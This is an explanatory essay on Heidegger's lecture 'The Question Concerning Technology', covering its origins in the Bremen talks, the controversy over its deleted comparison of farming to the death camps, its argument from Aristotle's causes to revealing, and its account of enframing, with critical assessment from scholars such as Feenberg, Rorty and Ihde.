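# Martin Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology": the argument and its reception

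## What was the lecture, and what question did it ask?

"The Question Concerning Technology" ("Die Frage nach der Technik") is a lecture that the German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave in Munich on 18 November 1953 and published in 1954. In it, Heidegger asks what technology is. The usual answer is that technology consists of the tools and machines people make to serve their ends. Heidegger accepts this answer as correct but incomplete. He argues that technology is primarily a way in which things appear to us, and that modern technology makes everything appear as stock on call for further use, including coal, rivers, forests and eventually people. The text is about thirty pages long, and philosophers of technology have argued with it since its publication.

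### Heidegger, being and the history of being

Heidegger (1889–1976) made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), and a year later he took a chair at the University of Freiburg. The university elected him rector in April 1933, shortly after Hitler came to power, and he joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. He resigned as rector after a year but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, stayed in the party until the regime ended in 1945. After denazification hearings, the French military government barred him from teaching. The ban ended in 1949, though the philosopher Babette Babich notes some dispute about the dates in *Constellating Technology*. He did not teach at Freiburg again until 1951. The lecture comes from the years when he was returning to public life, in large part through talks to audiences outside the university.

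Throughout his work, Heidegger asks what it means for something to be. The question has substance because the same object can count as something in very different ways. To a person writing a letter, a fountain pen is a thing to write with. It belongs with paper, a desk and a chair, and the writer hardly notices it. To someone who examines it because it has broken, it is a physical object with a certain shape and weight. "Being" is Heidegger's word for whatever makes a thing count as the thing it is. It is not another thing alongside the pen and the desk. This rough definition is enough for the lecture, but scholars disagree about how to make it more precise. Hubert Dreyfus and Thomas Sheehan take "being" to mean the intelligibility of things, while William Blattner takes it to mean the standards that anything must meet in order to be a thing at all.

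From the 1930s on, Heidegger held that being has a history. In each age of the West, things as a whole show up in one dominant way, which people receive without choosing it. For Plato, to be was to share in an unchanging form. In the modern period, it is to be something people can represent and produce, and in the technological age, a resource people can order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four or five ages, from the Greek through the Roman, the Christian and the modern to the technological. Heidegger draws them mostly from the great philosophers, because he thinks they put into words what everyone else in their time takes for granted.

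The American philosopher Richard Rorty called this history vacuous because Heidegger does not test it against ordinary events such as wars, inventions and reforms. Mark Okrent has replied that the history of being is correlated with ordinary history but is not merely a function of it. This is a fair reading of Heidegger, but it leaves most of Rorty's objection unanswered, because it is still unclear what event could show the account to be wrong. The objection applies to the lecture because the lecture's claim about modern technology is a claim about the latest of these ages.

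### From Bremen to Munich

The lecture began as one of four talks that Heidegger gave in a single day, 1 December 1949, to the Bremen Club, an audience of businessmen and city notables. The talks were "The Thing", "Das Ge-Stell", "The Danger" and "The Turning", under the general title "Insight into That Which Is". He repeated them the following March at Bühlerhöhe, near Baden-Baden, where the magazine *Der Spiegel* covered them as an "absolute exception" to the teaching ban.

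For the Munich lecture, Heidegger considerably expanded the second talk and added material from "The Danger", as Guzzi points out in a review of *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*. *Gestell* is an everyday German word for a rack or frame. Heidegger used it to name the essence of modern technology, and the standard English translation is "enframing".

Heidegger gave the lecture in 1953 as part of "The Arts in the Technological Age", a series that the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts organised under its president, Emil Preetorius. He spoke in the main auditorium of the Technische Hochschule, Munich's technical university. The combination of an engineering school and a series about art helps to explain why a lecture with so much about turbines and coal closes with the arts.

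Heidegger gave the lecture in 1953, the year listed in the bibliography of Monoskop's *Martin Heidegger*, an online reference work. The translator William Lovitt twice gives the date as 18 November 1955 in his preface to Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* (1977). This must be a mistake, because the Academy had printed the text in its yearbook in 1954.

Heidegger reprinted the lecture in 1954 in his own collection *Vorträge und Aufsätze* ("Lectures and Essays"), and in 1962 he reissued it with "The Turning" as a pamphlet, *Die Technik und die Kehre*. André Préau's French translation came out in 1958. Alexander (1973) translated the lecture into English for a thesis at McMaster University in Canada, after trying out drafts on students over two years, but Lovitt's 1977 translation is the best known.

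### The sentence that Heidegger left out

One difference between the Bremen and Munich texts has become notorious. In both, Heidegger describes how modern industry demands nitrogen from the air, ore from the earth, uranium from the ore and atomic energy from the uranium, and adds that farming has gone the same way. In 1949 he called agriculture a mechanised food industry, "in essence the same as the production of corpses" in gas chambers and death camps, and the same as starving countries by blockade and manufacturing hydrogen bombs (Andrew Mitchell's translation, in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, 2012). In the 1954 text these comparisons are gone, and the sentence reads only "Agriculture is now the mechanized food industry."

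A second change nearby, which has drawn less comment, also makes the later text milder. In the Bremen version, the chain that starts with the air and the soil ends in destruction on demand, while in the published lecture atomic energy can serve "either for destruction or for peaceful use".

Few people knew of the longer sentence for decades. Babich recounts that it became public when the philosopher Wolfgang Schirmacher gained access to the unpublished typescript and quoted from it, having promised not to do so out of context. The full German text followed in 1994, eighteen years after Heidegger's death. Nobody knows why Heidegger dropped the comparison. In the *New York Review of Books*, the reader Bruce Heinly argues that Heidegger does not seem to have been hiding anything, since the original lecture survived intact. The historian Peter Gordon replies that Heidegger may have suppressed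 the passage deliberately, but that nobody has yet established this. There is some reason for suspicion, because Sidonie Kellerer compared the 1950 printing of a 1938 lecture with what Heidegger had delivered and found that he had altered it to make himself look like an early opponent of the regime. Her finding is evidence about his habits, but it does not show why he changed this sentence.

Gordon objects that comparing mechanised farming to the camps erases the moral differences that matter most. Mechanised farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise starve, while the camps existed to kill. The phrase about producing corpses also avoids the word "murder" and leaves out who killed whom, which suggests a machine running by itself. Vadén (2014), in *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, similarly objects that the genocide disappears "as a drop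 in the sea" of the West's long forgetting of being, but still regards the passage as a good summary of what Heidegger thought about technology.

The best defence relies on the words "in essence". Jackson (2017), in a review of *M. O'Brien, Heidegger, history and the holocaust*, reports the philosopher Mahon O'Brien's argument that things can be the same in essence without being identical, morally or otherwise. On this reading, Heidegger claims that both involve the same way of seeing, in which everything, whether soil or human beings, appears as material to process efficiently. O'Brien supports this with the memoirs of Nazi officials, who saw the prisoners as a practical problem of logistics. Heidegger's other lectures that day also support the defence. In "The Danger" he insists that the same is never the identical, and he asks whether the victims of the camps can even be said to die, when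 they have become items of stock for the production of corpses. On Babich's reading, he means that the camps robbed people even of a death of their own, so he does not sound indifferent to them.

Jackson finds the defence thought-provoking but is still uneasy. If the world simply "revealed itself" to the killers in a certain way, they seem to bear little responsibility for what they did. O'Brien does not intend that conclusion, but the vocabulary makes it easy to draw.

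The defence answers the crudest charge, that Heidegger thought mechanised farming as wicked as genocide, but it does not answer Gordon's. If the two share one essence, whatever makes genocide a crime lies outside that essence, and an inquiry into the essence alone will not find it. The same limit applies to the published lecture, which lacks the offending words but uses the same method.

### What Heidegger asks

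Heidegger begins *The Question Concerning Technology* by telling his audience that questioning builds a path, and that they should attend to the path and not get stuck on single sentences. He then says he aims to prepare a "free relationship" to technology, one that opens human life to technology's essence.

A free relationship to technology would let people use technical things, and judge them, with some understanding of what they are dealing with. Heidegger holds that people who push technology forward, put up with it or try to escape it all remain chained to it, "whether we passionately affirm or deny it". In "The Danger", he had already described the critic who condemns technology as the catastrophe of the modern world but still runs after the latest improvement. The aim also bears uncomfortably on his politics, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still maintained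 decades after the 1930s that National Socialism had gone in the direction of an adequate relationship to the essence of technology.

Heidegger explains "essence" with the example of a tree. The essence of a tree is what runs through every tree and makes it a tree, and it is not itself another tree in the forest. He concludes that the essence of technology is likewise nothing technological. Lovitt, in his introduction to Heidegger, expects readers to lose patience at this claim and imagines one of them protesting that Heidegger must be wrong.

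In one sense the sentence is uncontroversial, since what all machines have in common is not another machine, just as redness is not a red object. But Heidegger also wants to say that people will never learn what technology is by building, improving or running it, and the tree example does not support that. A botanist can presumably learn a good deal about what a tree is by studying trees, and the example gives no reason why an engineer could not do the same for technology. The stronger claim depends on the rest of the lecture, where the word "essence" changes its meaning from what a thing is to the way it holds sway and endures through time.

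Heidegger next takes up the two answers he says everyone knows: technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. The two belong together because setting ends and finding means to them is a human activity. He calls the pair the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology. He finds it "uncannily correct" because it holds even for modern technology, which most people regard as something quite new. A radar station is more complicated than a weather vane, and a power plant on the Rhine is much larger than a sawmill in a Black Forest valley, but people built all four as means to ends.

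Heidegger objects that a correct statement may still miss the essence of a thing. In his usage, a correct statement picks out something that really belongs to the matter at hand, while a true one uncovers what the matter is. "Featherless biped," for example, correctly describes human beings and even distinguishes them from the other animals, but nobody learns from it what a human being is. Heidegger accepts that the instrumental definition of technology is correct, so critics who point out that hammers are obviously tools do not answer his argument. He finds the definition inadequate for his stated aim because "only the true" can bring people into a free relationship with what concerns them.

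If technology is only a means, it seems to be neutral, and all the good and evil lies in what people do with it. Heidegger attacks this view more sharply than any other, calling it the worst way of being at technology's mercy, worse than enthusiasm or hatred. He seems to think that enthusiasts and haters at least believe technology matters in itself, whereas anyone who believes it neutral has no reason to ask about anything beyond its users and their purposes. At this point in the lecture he asserts this without arguing for it, so a defender of neutrality can fairly wait for him to show what the neutral view misses.

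The same definition also underlies the wish to control technology. If technology is a means, the right relation to it is to handle it properly, and people say that they must get it "spiritually in hand". Heidegger observes that this will to mastery grows more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control. On the instrumental view, when a technology does unintended harm, the only explanation is that people handled it badly, and the only remedy is to handle it better. If the next attempt fails too, the call for mastery becomes louder, and the failure is never counted as evidence against the assumption that technology is something people can control.

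Heidegger then asks what would become of the will to master technology if it "were no mere means". Someone who sets out to master technology has already decided that it is an instrument that has got out of hand. If that decision leaves out the essence of technology, better control will not reveal that essence. This is no argument against safety rules for a reactor or running a dam well. But Heidegger has only supposed that technology is more than a means, and he still has to show it. He looks for the proof in the instrumental definition itself, by asking what a means is. A means brings something about, and what brings something about is a cause, so he turns to Aristotle's theory of causes.

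## How does Heidegger get from tools to "revealing", and is he right about the Greeks?

Heidegger needs only a few pages to get from tools to truth. Heidegger tells his audience that anyone who asks "step by step" what technology is as a means will arrive at revealing. The steps are these:

1. Technology is a means to an end.
2. A means brings something about, and the end determines which means people use, so means and ends both belong to causality.
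3. Philosophers have taught since Aristotle that there are four causes. Properly understood, these are four ways of being responsible for a thing.
4. Together, the four let a thing come into appearance that was not present before.
5. To let something come into appearance is to bring it forth, in Greek *poiesis*.
6. Bringing-forth happens only when something hidden comes out of hiding, and this is revealing, in Greek *aletheia*.
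7. Technology is therefore a way of revealing, and "no mere means".

Someone who holds the instrumental definition can accept the first two steps. After that, Heidegger repeatedly replaces a familiar word with a Greek one, which he translates in his own way. In *The Question Concerning Technê*, Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology at Simon Fraser University, calls the whole passage a "leap", the first of several.

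### The silver chalice

Heidegger's example is a silver chalice for use in a sacrificial rite. It probably comes from Aristotle's *Physics*, where "the silver of the bowl" illustrates one kind of cause. On the traditional account, the silver is the chalice's material cause, its shape the formal cause and the rite its final cause, or end. The silversmith is the efficient cause, because he produces the chalice. Heidegger complains that the efficient cause has become the standard for all causality, so much so that people no longer even count the final cause as a cause.

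He therefore goes back to the Greek word *aition*, which he takes to mean something that another thing is indebted to. The chalice is indebted to the silver for its material, and to the *eidos*, the look of a chalice, for being a chalice and not a brooch or a ring. It owes most to the rite, which places it in advance in the realm of consecration. Heidegger objects to translating *telos* as "purpose", because he takes it to mean the boundary that completes a thing, not an aim in somebody's head. At this boundary, he says, the thing does not stop but begins to be what it will be.

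That leaves the silversmith, who considers the silver, the look and the rite and gathers them together. The chalice begins with him, but Heidegger denies that he is an efficient cause.

The change of meaning matters because only the silversmith qualifies as a cause if a cause is what produces an effect. The silver merely undergoes what he does to it. If a cause is instead what the chalice is indebted to, there are four, and none can replace another. Rojcewicz (2006), in *The Gods and Technology*, compares the relation to the English phrase "much obliged", which people say to someone who helped them along without doing the thing for them. On this reading, the causes "abet" the chalice, and the craftsman is more like a midwife than someone who forces a shape onto passive material.

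The example idealizes craft, however. Feenberg, in *Heidegger and Marcuse*, points out that Heidegger never explains how the silver reached the workshop. Somebody had to mine it, which meant tearing it out of its surroundings and reducing it to raw material. Heidegger later treats this as typical of modern technology.

### Nature, craft and *techne*

*Poiesis* is the ordinary Greek word for making, and the source of the English "poetry". Heidegger stretches it to cover nature as well. He takes *physis*, the Greek word for nature, to mean the arising of something out of itself. A bud blooms by itself, whereas a chalice needs a craftsman. He therefore calls nature *poiesis* "in the highest sense", since it brings things forth without outside help. This also weakens the idea that technology is fundamentally a human activity. If a rose bush brings things forth too, bringing-forth does not depend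 on people, and the craftsman takes part in something wider than his own doing.

Heidegger borrows the contrast from Aristotle, who uses it in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to exclude nature from the province of art. Aristotle says that things produced by art have their origin in the maker, while natural things have it in themselves. Heidegger instead uses the contrast to rank nature and craft as higher and lower forms of one process. Feenberg shows that this was a late view. In his lectures of the 1920s and early 1930s, Heidegger had taken craft production as the model through which the Greeks understood all being, including nature. By 1939 he denied that craft helped in understanding nature.

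"Technology" comes from the Greek word *techne*, about which Heidegger makes two claims. The first is that it covered the fine arts as well as the craftsman's skills. He is right. Aristotle, for example, credits the sculptors Phidias and Polyclitus with wisdom in their *techne*. This claim matters at the end of the lecture, where Heidegger looks to art for a way out of the danger he sees in technology.

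Heidegger also says that *techne* was a kind of knowing. A shipbuilder sees in advance how the timber and the look will come together in the finished ship, and this determines how he builds. Heidegger concludes that what is decisive in *techne* "does not lie at all in making", and cites the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

The passage supports about half of this. Aristotle lists art (*techne*) among five states by which the soul possesses truth, alongside scientific knowledge, practical wisdom, philosophic wisdom and intuitive reason. Art concerns what may or may not come to be, whereas scientific knowledge concerns what cannot be otherwise. So a Greek philosopher did connect craft with truth, which most modern readers would not expect. But Aristotle says the soul possesses truth in these states "by way of affirmation or denial", which sounds much closer to true and false judgements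 than to things emerging from hiding. He also defines art as a capacity to make, guided by true reasoning, and says it "must be a matter of making". Heidegger keeps the link to knowledge but plays down the making, which Aristotle treats as inseparable from it.

### Aristotle's maker and Plato's sentence

Heidegger claims that what later ages called causality had, for the Greeks, "simply nothing at all to do with bringing about and effecting". He adds that Aristotle had neither the concept of an efficient cause nor a word for it.

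Heidegger's reading has some support. In the introduction to Ross and Vázquez's collection *Cause and Explanation in Ancient Philosophy* (2024), Alberto Ross notes that an agent producing an effect is only one sense of *aitia*, the related Greek noun, and that some scholars prefer to translate it as "explanation". Aristotle counts letters as causes of syllables and the ratio 2:1 as a cause of the octave, and a ratio is not an agent that produces an effect. The link with responsibility is sound too. Aristotle says that people blame a shipwreck on the absent pilot, whose presence would have kept the ship safe. In Homer, according to David Lévystone's chapter in Ross and Vázquez, the adjective *aitios* has to do with blame and guilt and is not causal at all. This early use helps Heidegger less than it might, because he tells his audience to set guilt aside and wants a sense closer to thanks.

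The claim about the efficient cause is much harder to defend. The third item on Aristotle's list is "the primary source of the change or coming to rest". His examples are a man who gives advice, the father of a child and, in general, "what makes of what is made". A few lines later he again lists the maker as a source of change. These phrases describe a cause that brings something about, and a silversmith clearly fits them, although Heidegger is right that "efficient cause" is a later Latin label and that Aristotle uses phrases rather than a single term.

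One detail in Aristotle does favour Heidegger. Aristotle explains the building of a house first by the builder and then by the art that the builder has mastered, and he calls the art the prior cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* concludes that the most accurate efficient cause of a bronze statue is the art of bronze-casting rather than the artisan who has mastered it. This is close to Heidegger's view that the silversmith contributes knowledge above all. But Aristotle still treats the art as the source of the change, and therefore as an efficient cause, while Heidegger denies that Aristotle has a concept of efficient cause.

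A less obvious difficulty lies in Heidegger's claim that what unites the four causes is that they all let something come into appearance. Rojcewicz takes him to mean that all four are causes in the same sense. But Aristotle says that "cause" has several senses, and that the sculptor's art and the bronze are both causes of a statue "only not in the same way". If anything unites the four, it is that each answers the question "why?", which is how Aristotle introduces them. On that account, nothing about the four causes leads to appearing or revealing, so the fourth step of Heidegger's argument fails.

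Heidegger next moves from the causes to bringing-forth, and his evidence is a sentence from Plato's *Symposium*. In W. R. M. Lamb's standard 1925 translation, the whole cause of anything that passes "from not being into being" is "composing or poetry". In Heidegger's version, every "occasion" for what goes forward into "presencing" from what is not presencing is "bringing-forth". He has changed "cause", "being" and "making" (Lamb's "composing or poetry"), and all three changes favour his conclusion.

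Heidegger also stops quoting too early, just before Plato concludes that the products of all the arts are kinds of poetry and their craftsmen are all poets. The speaker, Diotima, is explaining to Socrates how people come to use the name of a whole for one of its parts. They call only verse and music "poetry", she says, although all making deserves the name, and they do the same with "love". She does not mention nature. Her phrase "anything whatever" is broad enough to include a blossom, so Heidegger's extension of the term to nature does not contradict her, but it is his own idea.

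### Can the Greeks' experience rescue the reading?

Heidegger's defenders can reply that he was trying to recover an understanding behind the Greek texts, one the philosophers themselves may only partly have put into words, rather than to report Aristotle's opinions. He speaks of causality "as the Greeks thought it" and of what they "experienced" in being responsible. Some of Aristotle's examples fit this reading well, since an adviser does not impose a form on anyone and a father does not manufacture his child. Rojcewicz defends the reading but concedes that its basis in Aristotle is "by no means obvious" without the closest possible reading of the text.

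If, on this reply, the Greeks' experience can differ from what Greek authors wrote, then quotations from those authors can no longer settle what that experience was. Heidegger cannot cite the *Nicomachean Ethics* as evidence for his view of *techne* and then discount the *Physics* where it conflicts with that view. He would need an independent way to tell which passages preserve the experience and which obscure it, and he does not offer one in the lecture.

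Heidegger had done far more work on Aristotle than the lecture shows. Feenberg describes Heidegger's courses from the 1920s and 1930s as extremely careful, even brilliant, close readings that nevertheless keep finding that Aristotle anticipated Heidegger. In his *Reply to Dahlstrom and Scharff* (2006), Feenberg writes that Heidegger interprets the Greeks as predecessors of his own theory rather than following them. This seems the fairest description, and it means that Heidegger's agreement with the Greeks as he reads them is not separate evidence that he is right.

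### What survives if the history is wrong

Part of Heidegger's argument does not depend on his reading of the Greeks. Making something requires first seeing it as something. Before the silversmith starts hammering, he has to see the lump in front of him as silver that can be shaped, and the thing he is going to make as a vessel for a rite. Ordinary experience supports this modest claim, but the claim needs some qualifying, because people often find out what they are making as they go. Aristotle quotes the poet Agathon's line that "art loves chance and chance loves art". Still, even a potter who hits on a new shape by accident has to recognise it as a good bowl to keep it.

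The modest claim also gives Heidegger a better reason than his translations for calling technology "no mere means". People can use a hammer as a means only if they already see it as something for driving nails. Not every such way of seeing can be another tool that people adopt because it is useful, since they would first have to see it as useful. At some point, then, seeing things as means has to come before using them as means. However, a supporter of the instrumental definition can accept all of this and add that the seeing is a skill or belief of the people who use the tools, so we learn something about them but nothing new about technology.

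Heidegger argues that all manufacturing depends on revealing, then draws the much stronger conclusion that technology is a way of revealing and belongs to the realm "where aletheia, truth, happens". This does not follow, because a thing need not be a kind of whatever it depends on. Baking, for example, depends on heat but is not a kind of heat. His claim that *techne* is itself a kind of knowing would support the conclusion for the craftsman's skill, but technology also includes the hammers, workshops and finished goods, as he says when setting out the instrumental definition.

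A second weakness is that Heidegger uses "appearance" both for existing and for showing up to someone, as Feenberg observes. A chalice at the bottom of a river exists but is hidden, whereas one that nobody has made yet isn't hidden, because there is nothing to hide. When the silversmith finishes a chalice, it comes into existence and also becomes visible as a chalice, so the example makes the two look like one event. Plato's sentence is about coming into existence, but Heidegger needs it to be about coming out of hiding, and he gets that reading by translating "being" as "presencing". He may have good reasons for thinking that to be is to show up in some way, since much of his philosophy concerns that question, but he does not argue for it here.

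Heidegger also does not explain why revealing should be called truth. People can mistake one thing for another, as when a smith takes plated brass for silver, and Aristotle allows for failures like this when he describes lack of art as making with a false course of reasoning. In the lecture, Heidegger distinguishes truth as revealing from truth as the correctness of an idea, but he does not say what a false revealing would be. He later gave up equating *aletheia* with truth. The argument might lose little if it referred only to "revealing", though its conclusion would sound much less important.

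Finally, Feenberg asks how making artefacts, "a rather limited human activity after all", could determine how a whole world shows up. He finds an answer in Heidegger's earlier *Being and Time*, where people first meet things by using them and only afterwards observe them, so practical dealings open up a world before any theory does. That would justify the importance the lecture gives to making. By the mid-1930s, however, Heidegger no longer thought that equipment and *techne* were an adequate model for revealing. In "The Thing", first given at Bremen, he faulted Plato and Aristotle for confusing what a thing is with the look that guides its maker. In 1953 he was therefore relying on an account of making that he had partly abandoned.

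Heidegger raises one more objection, that all this may hold for Greek craftsmen but not for modern technology, which runs on machines and exact science. He answers that modern technology "too is a revealing". Feenberg finds this abrupt. The origin of the word "technology" in *techne* cannot prove the claim, since a word can stay in use after the thing it first named is gone. Support for it has to come from what Heidegger goes on to say about coal, rivers and power stations.

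## What is new in modern technology, and why does Heidegger call it a danger?

Heidegger holds that craft and modern technology both reveal things, but in different ways. A silversmith brings forth a chalice, while the revealing in modern technology is a demand on nature "that it supply energy that can be extracted and stored as such". Heidegger calls this second kind of revealing challenging-forth and explains it mostly by contrasting old examples with new ones.

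### From the windmill to the power station

Heidegger argues that an old windmill does not make the same demand on nature, although it also takes energy from it. Its sails depend entirely on the wind's blowing, so the miller has to wait when the wind drops, and the mill does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it. In a coal district, people dig out coal and stockpile it so that the sun's warmth stored in it is available on call. The heat makes steam, which turns the wheels of a factory. People want the coal only for its use, and the aim throughout is the maximum yield at the minimum expense.

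Heidegger describes farming with the German verb *bestellen*, which can mean to till a field or to order goods. The peasant placed the seed "in the keeping of the forces of growth" and watched over its increase. The mechanised food industry orders food from the soil, much as other industries order nitrogen from the air.

Heidegger's fullest example is the Rhine. The old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The hydroelectric plant, by contrast, dams the river and makes it part of the plant. The river is now a supplier of water power, and what it is depends on what a power station is.

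Heidegger lists five operations in challenging-forth: unlocking, transforming, storing, distributing and switching about. At the Rhine plant, the dam and turbines unlock the pressure of the water, and the generators transform it into current. A long-distance station and its cables distribute the current, and operators switch it from one user to another as demand changes. Storing fits less well, because plants on the Rhine mostly generate from the river's flow as it arrives and store little water. In this respect they resemble the windmill more than the coal heap.

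Heidegger imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He answers, "Perhaps. But how?" and says the river is there only for inspection by tour groups sent by the vacation industry. He contrasts this river with the one in "The Rhine", a hymn by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843).

Plunkett (2021), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, draws the contrast without relying on storage. When people used the river as a resource in the past, it could still be other things as well, but now it appears only as a resource. This is probably the best short statement of what Heidegger means, and it makes his claim a very strong one.

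### Standing-reserve, and the people who order it

Heidegger calls what things become under this demand *Bestand*, or standing-reserve. He contrasts it with *Gegenstand*, the German word for "object", which literally means something that stands over against a person. He grants that people can describe an airliner on a runway as an object, but thinks they then miss what it is. It stands there to ensure the possibility of transport, and every one of its parts must be ready for take-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that pieces of stock are interchangeable. For example, an airline can replace a grounded aircraft with another of the same type.

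Heidegger thinks the people who do the ordering are also among the things ordered. As evidence he cites the current talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. His main example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same forest path as his grandfather. The timber industry now commands him, "whether he knows it or not". It needs cellulose for paper, and the paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which produce a public opinion that is also available on demand.

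Heidegger nevertheless insists that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in ordering as a way of revealing. The forester, unlike the trees, takes part by seeing the trees as a supply of cellulose.

### Enframing, and why Heidegger puts it before physics

Heidegger uses *Gestell*, or enframing, to name the demand that gathers people into revealing everything as standing-reserve. The German prefix *Ge-* often marks a collection, as in *Gebirge* (mountain range), from *Berg* (mountain). *Ge-stell* gathers the kinds of *stellen*, or setting, that he has described, such as setting upon, setting in order and setting up.

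Heidegger distinguishes enframing from machines. Rods, pistons and chassis belong to technology, as does the work of assembling them, but he says that all this activity only responds to enframing. Even if operators switched off every turbine on the Rhine, people could still regard the river as a supplier of power.

Heidegger also denies that this way of revealing is a human decision. People can make this or that, but they do not control how things show themselves. He gives the example of Plato, who he thinks did not make things appear in the light of Ideas but responded to what addressed him. Heidegger concludes that revealing happens neither beyond all human doing nor "decisively through man".

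Presumably nobody decided to see rivers as power supplies, but Heidegger does not explain why enframing could not still be an unplanned human product. German grammar is such a product, since it came about entirely through what speakers did, without anyone deciding on it.

"Destining" is Heidegger's term for the sending that starts people on a way of revealing, and he denies that it is a fate that compels them. He uses a pun to explain that a person can be one who hears (*Hörender*) without being in bondage (*höriger*). Someone who notices the claim that destining makes on them no longer has to push on blindly with technology or curse it as the devil's work.

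Heidegger argues that the essence of modern technology was already at work in modern physics, even though physics began in the seventeenth century and machine power only in the second half of the eighteenth. He accepts these dates, which make technology look like applied science. But even as pure theory, he argues, physics sets nature up as a system of forces that people can calculate in advance, and physicists then use experiments to test whether nature appears in that form. He therefore calls physics the "herald of Enframing", and says that what comes first in the order of essence becomes apparent to people last.

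Heidegger has a point, since physicists had to look for calculable forces before they could find them. But the same facts fit a more ordinary explanation, in which physicists learned to treat nature as calculable, succeeded, and passed the habit on to engineers and manufacturers. Physics would then be a source of the technological outlook rather than its herald. Heidegger says that this chronological explanation is correct but misses the truth, which gives his listeners no way to choose between the two explanations.

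Heidegger also draws on the physicist Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who spoke at the same Munich event. The two had been talking since 1935, and *Heidegger's Concept of Science* (2024) reports that Heidegger told a colleague he wanted above all for Heisenberg to hear him. Heisenberg argued in his lecture that every observation of an elementary particle disturbs it, so the mathematics of quantum theory describes our knowledge of the particles and no longer the particles themselves. Physicists accepted this because they could still clearly predict how an experiment would turn out.

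Heidegger takes this as a sign of enframing. He says physicists can give up picturing nature, but never the requirement that it remain "orderable as a system of information". *Heidegger's Concept of Science* argues that he saw here the start of a new age, in which even the object disappears into standing-reserve and physicists value a model for what it lets them predict and do. Most commentators, including Taylor Carman, think he saw no such break. His own statements support both readings, since he said at Bremen that atomic physics "remains the same physics" but wrote in 1953 that objecthood was changing into the standing of stock. Either way, the evidence depends on Heisenberg's interpretation of quantum theory. David Bohm had published a rival interpretation in 1952, in which particles have definite positions whether or not anyone observes them.

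### Is the contrast between old and new real?

Large-scale extraction is much older than modern technology. Roman miners in north-western Spain used stored water to bring down whole hillsides for their gold. Millers have also long dammed streams to hold back water until they needed it. A millpond therefore stores energy, which Heidegger says the windmill does not do, so the watermill is a harder case for his contrast between older and modern technology.

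Heidegger's own earlier work also complicates his claim that modern technology is new in revealing nature as a resource. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he had said in *Being and Time* (1927) that people in their everyday work encounter the wood as a forest of timber and the mountain as a quarry of rock. He was describing how useful things ordinarily appear, not a feature of a particular age.

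The American philosopher Don Ihde thinks nostalgia explains the contrast. He dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979 and later regretted it, partly because he saw that Heidegger's analysis gave the same result for every technology. Ginev (2011), reviewing Ihde's *Heidegger's Technologies*, reports that Ihde finds in Heidegger a nostalgic preference for the craftsman's handwork, and objects that there is no earlier time of authentic life to which anyone could return. The critic George Steiner similarly called Heidegger a thoroughgoing agrarian. O'Brien (2004), in *Commentary on Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology"*, rejects the charge but accepts that a defender of Heidegger must show, without sentimentality, that a spade and a mechanical digger differ in essence.

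Heidegger denies having "the absurd wish to revive what is past", and the lecture doesn't recommend going back to windmills. But his examples idealize the past. He describes a peasant watching over the growing seed and doesn't mention failed harvests or rent.

Heidegger's defenders can reply that the contrast concerns how things as a whole show up, not the features of particular devices. For this reason, Ginev doubts that Ihde can refute Heidegger by listing technologies that do not fit his account, such as musical instruments. On this reading, the Roman mine is not a counterexample. Romans could treat one hillside as ore while other hills, springs and groves remained sacred to them, so the earth did not show up to them as only a store of materials.

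This is the right reply, but it makes the claim hard to check. If the Rhine is standing-reserve even when tourists go to admire it, as Heidegger says, it is hard to think of any experience of a river that would be evidence against his claim. Yet he also expects his audience to hear another Rhine in Hölderlin's hymn, so the river cannot literally have been "nothing but a resource" to everyone in 1953.

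Elsewhere in the lecture he is more careful and says that things become standing-reserve "more or less distinctly". Historians could test this claim about degree by comparing how foresters, farmers and hospital managers described and counted what they dealt with in 1750 and in 1950, and by asking whether other ways of valuing a wood or a patient had become less common. The evidence might support Heidegger's claim.

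It would also partly answer Rorty's charge that the history of being is empty. If Okrent is right that the history of being is correlated with ordinary history, records like these should bear on it. But then Heidegger cannot set dates aside whenever they are inconvenient, as he does with physics. Even a favorable result would establish only that attitudes and institutions had changed, not that a destining had sent the change.

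### What the danger is

Heidegger calls enframing the "supreme danger". He thinks every destining is a danger, because people can misread what shows itself. Where everything appears as cause and effect, for example, even God can sink to the level of an efficient cause. He says that the threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines, and that there is "no demonry of technology".

Heidegger calls modern technology a danger partly because of how it changes people's view of themselves. When everything concerns them only as stock, their only role is to order it, and they come to the point where they will have to be taken as stock too. He has already said that people never really become stock, so the danger lies in how they are taken. Meanwhile, they pose as lords of the earth. Everything they meet seems to be their own construct, and in the end they seem to meet only themselves.

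Heisenberg had said in his lecture that man now "faces only himself". He compared modern humanity to a ship with so much iron in it that its compass needle points to the ship instead of north. Heidegger agrees that the world must look this way today, but he thinks the appearance is false. In his view, people nowhere meet their own essence, because they believe they have made everything and so do not notice that enframing is a claim on them to which they are responding.

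Enframing also "drives out every other possibility of revealing", above all bringing-forth, and it hides that it is itself a way of revealing. An engineer who sees the Rhine as so many megawatts usually thinks he is seeing what is there, rather than seeing it in one way among several. If everyone saw rivers like this, nobody would notice that other ways of seeing them were missing.

Scholars disagree about what exactly would be lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several accounts:

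- Hubert Dreyfus holds that the technological age pursues flexibility and efficiency for their own sake. Practices that resist this, such as friendship, either shrink or change into something else, as when friendship becomes networking. Since a new understanding of being would have to grow out of such marginal practices, their loss could leave people unable to receive one.
- Mark Wrathall holds that technology turns everything into an option. People can always choose again, so no choice commits them to anything, and nothing matters more than their passing whims.
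- Iain Thomson holds that people reduce everything, themselves included, to meaningless resources awaiting optimisation.

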